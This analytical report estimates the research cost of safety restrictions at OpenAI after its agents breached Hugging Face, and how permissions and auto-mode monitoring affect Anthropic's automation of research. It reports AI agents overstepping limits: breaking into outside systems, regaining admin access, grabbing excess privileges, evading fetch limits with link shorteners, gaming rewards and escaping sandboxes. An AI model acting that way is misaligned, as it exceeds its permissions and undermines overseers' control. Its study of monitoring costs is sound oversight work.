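When it first disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". In August it described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It has some reason to stress the cost, because an expensive response looks serious to regulators and, since November, to the court hearing California's suit. The details it has published allow a rough estimate of the total.

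| Restriction | Work affected | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | 4% of a year |
| Hold on the largest run | One training run | At most 39 days, or 11% of a year |
| Monitoring | Tool-using training and tests of the strongest models | 17% less work from the same computing budget |
| Investigation | None directly | $4 million to $15 million of computing |

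The 39 days began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and ended on 28 August, when it restarted the run. The true delay could be shorter, since OpenAI may not have planned to start the run in July. The investigation figure comes from outside experts who spoke to Fortune and excludes staff time.

Monitoring will probably slow research the most in the long run. OpenAI estimates that the monitors use about 20% as much computing as the inference they check, so a fixed computing budget supports about 83% (100 ÷ 120) as much monitored work as before. At that rate, OpenAI loses the equivalent of almost nine weeks of monitored work a year.

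The real loss is probably smaller. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its largest training runs before July, so some of the 20% isn't new. A particular project may also be waiting for a researcher's decision rather than for computing power. And a company that doubles its computing power every year gains 20% in a little over three months, so the overhead works like a single delay of that length rather than a loss that keeps growing.

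The effect on OpenAI's research as a whole is harder to estimate. If the paused training normally used 30% of the company's research computing, and the chips it ran on sat idle for two weeks, OpenAI lost about 1.2% of a year's research computing. It lost less if it used the chips for something else. But if other projects couldn't proceed without the paused models, the whole research programme might have been delayed by two weeks.

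OpenAI also moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment. Some of their effort went into tools that OpenAI can reuse, such as automated tests of its sandboxes, so not all of it was lost to research.

A delay also matters more if competitors keep going. If every lab had paused for the same two weeks, OpenAI would have lost the same amount of training without falling behind its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found its own models breaching outside systems during tests, but said its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that labs and countries need tools to coordinate such slowdowns.

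### The intrusion or Astra?

OpenAI also slowed down because of Astra, its next major model. On 7 August it announced that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

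Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready. OpenAI would have had to restrict its work on Astra even if its agents had not broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that many workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity were still waiting on 18 August.

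OpenAI has not clearly separated the two causes in its explanations. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, says that the company paused certain training, including some of Astra's, after the intrusion to strengthen its systems. It also says that the larger runs the company held back were for future versions of Astra.

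The clearest account of the delay comes from a spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). The spokesperson said Astra was some weeks late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe. "Everything" is an exaggeration, since OpenAI had said other research continued. The statement suggests that both the pause and the safety work contributed to the delay, but it doesn't specify how many weeks each added.

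Adding the two delays together would probably overstate the total, because both problems called for better sandboxes and more monitoring. Suppose the intrusion alone would have delayed Astra by three weeks and the Critical rating alone by four. If OpenAI could finish all the work in five weeks by doing much of it at the same time, the intrusion would have added only one week to the delay.

The two causes may also be connected. OpenAI says Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but another model from the same family regained administrator access to OpenAI's research systems on 19 July. That could have made the company more cautious about Astra than Astra's test scores alone would have.

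### Astra's release and what the delay bought

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August but kept holding back some smaller experimental ones. On 1 September it confirmed GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating, the first it had given any model. It launched the model two days later for a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

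Some of the added caution also affects customers. A monitor can pause Astra if it appears to be doing something unauthorised, and OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. The user may then have to review the action in ChatGPT and Codex, while a task run through the API stops.

The delay may also have made Astra safer to use as an agent. OpenAI gave it the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment with tempting opportunities to break out. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to take them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI says much of the improvement came from long-running projects, so the delay can't account for all of it. If Astra is less likely to misbehave, OpenAI can grant it more autonomy at the same risk tolerance, which could make up for some of the lost time.

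### OpenAI's pace after the pause

OpenAI soon produced some of its most impressive results. On 8 September it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra helped solve long-standing mathematical problems and scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

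These results show that the pause didn't cripple OpenAI, though the company might have had the same results two weeks earlier without it. If OpenAI ran the 10,000 agents after July, the new rules evidently still allowed it to use agents on a very large scale.

In November, Pachocki published a record of how OpenAI's models had improved at predicting text. During pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, and its average error is called its loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that labs use loss to set shared safety standards.

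METR analysed the data two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February. Pretraining at OpenAI has therefore improved about seven times faster since February than before.

This acceleration began five months before the intrusion, so the pause can't explain it. The acceleration also can't show that the pause did no harm. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI stopped. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though the later model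 was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, so even a large setback in those stages could fail to show up in the loss.

Even a complete halt in pretraining would have been hard to see in a line fitted to about a dozen models, because two weeks of progress at the new rate lowers the loss by only 0.006.

The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from all its accumulated research at once. If so, some of this year's speed comes from catching up, and progress could slow for reasons unrelated to safety rules. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is partly due to measurement error, though he doubts it.

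A better test would compare reinforcement learning before and after July, for example by counting the training runs OpenAI finished each month and measuring how much each one improved the model. OpenAI hasn't published those figures, and no one outside the company has checked its account of the slowdown. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, but their investigation didn't cover the company's response to the intrusion.

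### Would smaller restrictions have cost less?

The easiest precaution would have been to monitor the tests from the start. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It improved those monitors with the benefit of hindsight, so the version it had in early July might have done worse. But the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, so even a less sensitive monitor might have flagged them.

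Suppose cybersecurity tests use 1% of OpenAI's research computing. Monitoring them would add a fifth of that, or 0.2%. If the training that OpenAI later paused uses half of its research computing, a two-week pause would lose about 1.9% of a year's total. Monitoring would then be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of such a pause by more than about 10 percentage points, even without counting the harm to Hugging Face. In the spring, OpenAI might reasonably have considered that chance too small to justify the extra computing, but this would have been much harder to argue after the alert on 27 June.

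Stopping the test on 27 June would have used up even less research capacity. If the run used 0.1% of OpenAI's research computing, stopping it for a week would have lost about 0.002% of a year's total. Stopping it for 20 false alarms a year would have lost only 0.04%. Stopping the main training runs as a precaution would lose far more.

Smaller restrictions don't always work, however. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had taken over, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. Removing the impossible tasks might have helped more, since 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. But nobody could be sure which of those 198 were impossible, and a test of the limits of a model's ability needs tasks that earlier models failed.

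Acting earlier could have spared OpenAI the emergency shutdown, the investigation and perhaps the two-week pause. OpenAI probably would still have had to monitor Astra, because the Critical rating required it. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its training records more closely and discovered that it had been rewarding agents for probing their surroundings and sharing information without permission. If it had stopped the June test without asking why the agents were cooperating, a more capable model might have learned the same habits.

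## Anthropic: how far permissions limit the automation of its own research

OpenAI's two-week pause had a clear beginning and end, so the loss was fairly easy to estimate. A check that delays every project slightly is harder to notice, and could cause a larger loss at a lab where agents do much of the work. Anthropic's figures on its own use of Claude suggest that permission prompts now take up little of its researchers' time, although its other precautions have held up some work for weeks.

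### What Claude does inside Anthropic

Anthropic said in its August announcement that all its internal use of Claude Code defaults to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews risky actions. Anthropic's staff were already intervening less often in each session during late 2025.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's most autonomous agents work either in a sandbox or under auto mode's classifier. Its computing clusters block outbound traffic by default, so an agent running on them can't simply download a dataset from the internet.

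Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which cites the company's securities filing. In the third quarter, daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level. But code is a poor measure of research, because a good experiment may need very little code.

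### How Anthropic measured the 26%

Anthropic therefore also estimates how much of its research and development Claude leads. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists this as one of three measures that could help outsiders follow AI development. The other two cover the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI involvement in developing its models. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, compiled about 15,000 development tasks, and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no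 AI involvement to full autonomy.

At the "Led" level, just below full autonomy, Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. For example, a researcher might ask why a training run has become unstable, and Claude would read the logs, test several explanations and propose a fix. If the researcher chose each test and Claude ran it, the work would probably count as collaboration.

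Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous. A task that Anthropic requires a person to supervise can't count as fully autonomous, so the lack of such work is not a measure of what Claude could do alone.

Claude's ratings of its own contribution could also be wrong. Suppose Claude really led 19% of the work and collaborated on 71%. If the rater mistook one in ten collaborative tasks for led ones, it would report that Claude led 26%. That error couldn't explain the whole rise from under 1% unless the rater had also become more generous since February. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), which gave it a commercial reason to present Claude as productive.

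### What the automatic checks blocked

During one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It also queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic says auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

In another case, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In a third, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Each time it was blocked, Claude found a safer method or consulted the user.

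Anthropic's incident log includes a smaller version of the cluster accident. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to a colleague, who might have lost days of work.

A block can therefore shorten research as well as delay it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's real-time checks covered more than 1 billion agent decisions in August and blocked about 1 in 47,000, which works out to more than 21,000 blocks. At that rate, a project in which an agent made 5,000 decisions would have about a 10% chance of being interrupted at least once. In Anthropic's March test, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, a far higher rate, so the two figures probably cover different kinds of decisions.

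Suppose each of the 21,000 blocks was a mistake that delayed an agent by two minutes, and an hour of an agent's time costs $20. The blocks would cost $14,000 a month. If one more block saved a training job on 400 GPUs from losing 12 hours of work, at $3 per GPU-hour, it would save $14,400, more than all the mistakes cost. Training jobs normally save their progress at intervals, so the loss might be less than 12 hours, but the researchers would also lose time restarting the job.

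Running the checks may cost more than the interruptions. If each check cost a hundredth of a cent, 1 billion checks a month would cost $100,000, and the system would need to prevent about eight such accidents a month to cover that. Anthropic chose its examples to promote auto mode and hasn't published how often accidents of this size nearly happen, so the net effect on its research could be positive or negative, but it is likely to be small for a company that trains frontier models.

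### Training pauses

Anthropic's larger delays came from restrictions on training and testing. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic paused some of its own work in response.

Anthropic reports that it stopped outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks, it also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of scored tasks that a model practises on during training. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a person to review them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has stopped developing new models.

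By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and people had to decide what to do with each one its software flagged. In April, it imposed an earlier restriction that also lasted about a month, freezing all changes to the environments used in its main training runs. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments in those runs, including broken tasks and scoring rules that a model could cheat.

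The freeze delayed new environments, but training on the faulty ones could have done more harm. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. Anthropic later trained a model deliberately on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. An agent that behaved this way would need much tighter permissions.

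The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, and some researchers moved temporarily from pretraining or reinforcement learning to safeguards. Most teams had finished this work by early summer. These measures slowed people's work as well as agents', so they don't show how much permissions limit automation. The share of research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% over the same months, though it might have risen further without the measures.

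### The October disclosure and the internet restriction

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. It had also worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool.

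Some of the cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the incidents it disclosed in July. But the link-shortening cases show that an agent may treat a restriction as an obstacle to its task.

Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This mainly affects research on what agents do online, such as finding current information, comparing prices or completing forms. Researchers can use saved or simulated copies of websites instead, but someone has to build them, and they may lack the broken links and unexpected pages that make the real web difficult. Tests of mathematics or of coding in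 a closed project should be affected little, because they don't need live web access.

Simulated websites can also make a test less informative, because a model that thinks a website is fake may behave less carefully than it would with a real customer's account. In the July incidents, the models had been told that their environments were simulated, and Anthropic suspects that they explained away evidence that they were on the real internet.

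The restriction probably does little to slow agents that help with Anthropic's research. Southern describes it as applying to evaluations, not to the agents that staff use to write code and run experiments.

### Approvals in a 100-hour project

Even a small amount of human approval can become important when other work speeds up. In an invented example, a research project takes 100 hours without agents. An agent can do 80 hours of that work ten times faster, in 8 hours. People still spend 15 hours on judgement, such as choosing the question and interpreting the results, and 5 hours on approvals. The project now takes 28 hours, making it 3.6 times as fast.

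Approvals took up 5% of the original project and take up 18% of the new one. Removing them would shorten the new project to 23 hours and raise the speed-up to 4.3 times. Other improvements would have effects of a similar size.

| Change to the 28-hour project | Hours left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 3.6 times |
| Agent works twice as fast again | 24 | 4.2 times |
| No approvals | 23 | 4.3 times |
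| Half as much human judgement | 20.5 | 4.9 times |

Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. The part of a job that doesn't speed up limits the speed of the whole, so even an infinitely fast agent would leave 20 hours of work here.

The example assumes that the steps happen one after another and that nobody does anything useful while waiting. A researcher can run several projects at once, so waiting wastes less time. The example also assumes that the agent's work is correct, that it never has to wait for computing power, and that approvals prevent no mistakes. If removing approvals created a 10% chance of an accident that set the work back 50 hours, the expected loss of 5 hours would cancel the whole gain.

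The waiting time at Anthropic is also probably less than five hours, because an AI model reviews most risky actions there. If automatic review cut the waiting to half an hour, the project would take 23.5 hours, and removing the remaining approvals would make it only about 2% faster. A lab that has adopted auto mode already has most of the gain from removing prompts.

### What agents still can't do well

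One test suggests that agents would struggle with parts of AI research even if nobody restricted them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

Two newer models, which already had information about the human method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and models have improved since July.

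Failures like these could reduce the speed-up more than approvals do. If researchers rejected half the agent's projects in the earlier example and had to start them again, each accepted result would take 56 hours instead of 28. The speed-up would fall to 1.8 times, and removing approvals would raise it only to 2.2 times.

Claude's research judgement seems to be improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on moments in real research sessions when the next step wasn't obvious. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A project with ten such decisions could still easily go wrong, since a model that is right 64% of the time would get all ten right in only about 1% of projects.

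Human review is harder to classify because it serves both safety and quality. The Next Web reports that human code review has become a constraint inside Anthropic. In Epoch AI's test, the models' write-ups overstated their results, so a lab that accepted them without checking might have built its next experiments on a method that barely worked. Removing that kind of review could slow research even if it caused no accidents.

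Anthropic already leaves most oversight to software. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and only about 50 of the highest-priority ones go to people, according to IT之家. Reading 50 transcripts takes little of the company's time, but Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false alarms.

### Computing power

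An agent can write an experiment in minutes, but a training run that tests the idea may occupy hundreds of chips for days. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software depends on both research labour and the computing power available for experiments:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

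If computing power stays fixed and labour becomes 3.6 times as productive, progress roughly doubles. Removing approvals in the 100-hour example makes labour about 22% more productive but speeds up progress by only 11%, because the lab doesn't have the computing power to run more experiments.

The same formula shows why Anthropic's code figures can mislead. If 45 times as much code per engineer meant 45 times as much research labour, progress would be about eight times as fast even without more computing power. Thomas Kwa examines a stricter limit, though others at METR dispute his conclusions. If coding once took half of everyone's time and the other half can't speed up, even unlimited coding speed can at most double useful output. Staff could test many more ideas without finding good ones more often.

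Researchers disagree about how much faster people would have to work to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times as fast. It also quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company was seeing. On Anthropic's estimate, a few hours of approvals per project would hardly affect the pace of progress.

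### Is caution the limit that matters?

The best evidence that permissions aren't severely holding Claude back comes from METR, which investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This much acceleration would be surprising if permissions were a severe constraint.

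The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more computing power for experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. That would make computing power a more important limit than METR's figure suggests, but it wouldn't make permissions more important.

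METR's result also fits with Epoch AI's, because METR measured progress mostly on tasks with clear answers, while Epoch AI asked for a new idea. Agents could be speeding up the engineering that makes up a large part of research while people still choose the directions.

Caution is more likely to be a limit in the future than it is now. If the agent in the 100-hour example became 100 times faster than a person instead of ten times, the project would take 20.8 hours, and the 5 hours of approvals would be 24% of it. Better judgement by Claude would reduce the time people spend on the rest of their work in the project, raising that share further. Approvals that add little time today could then become the slowest step, especially for experiments so large that Anthropic wants a person to authorise each one.

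That point may be close. Anthropic stated in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace, where AI's own work could plausibly explain the speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, warns that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away.

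Anthropic might choose to keep approvals even if they became the main bottleneck. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and Kaplan, its chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". In the example with the faster agent, keeping the approvals would limit the speed-up to 4.8 times instead of 6.3. A lab that wants people to understand each step before the next one begins might accept that, but a competitor without the same rule would finish its projects in about a quarter less time.
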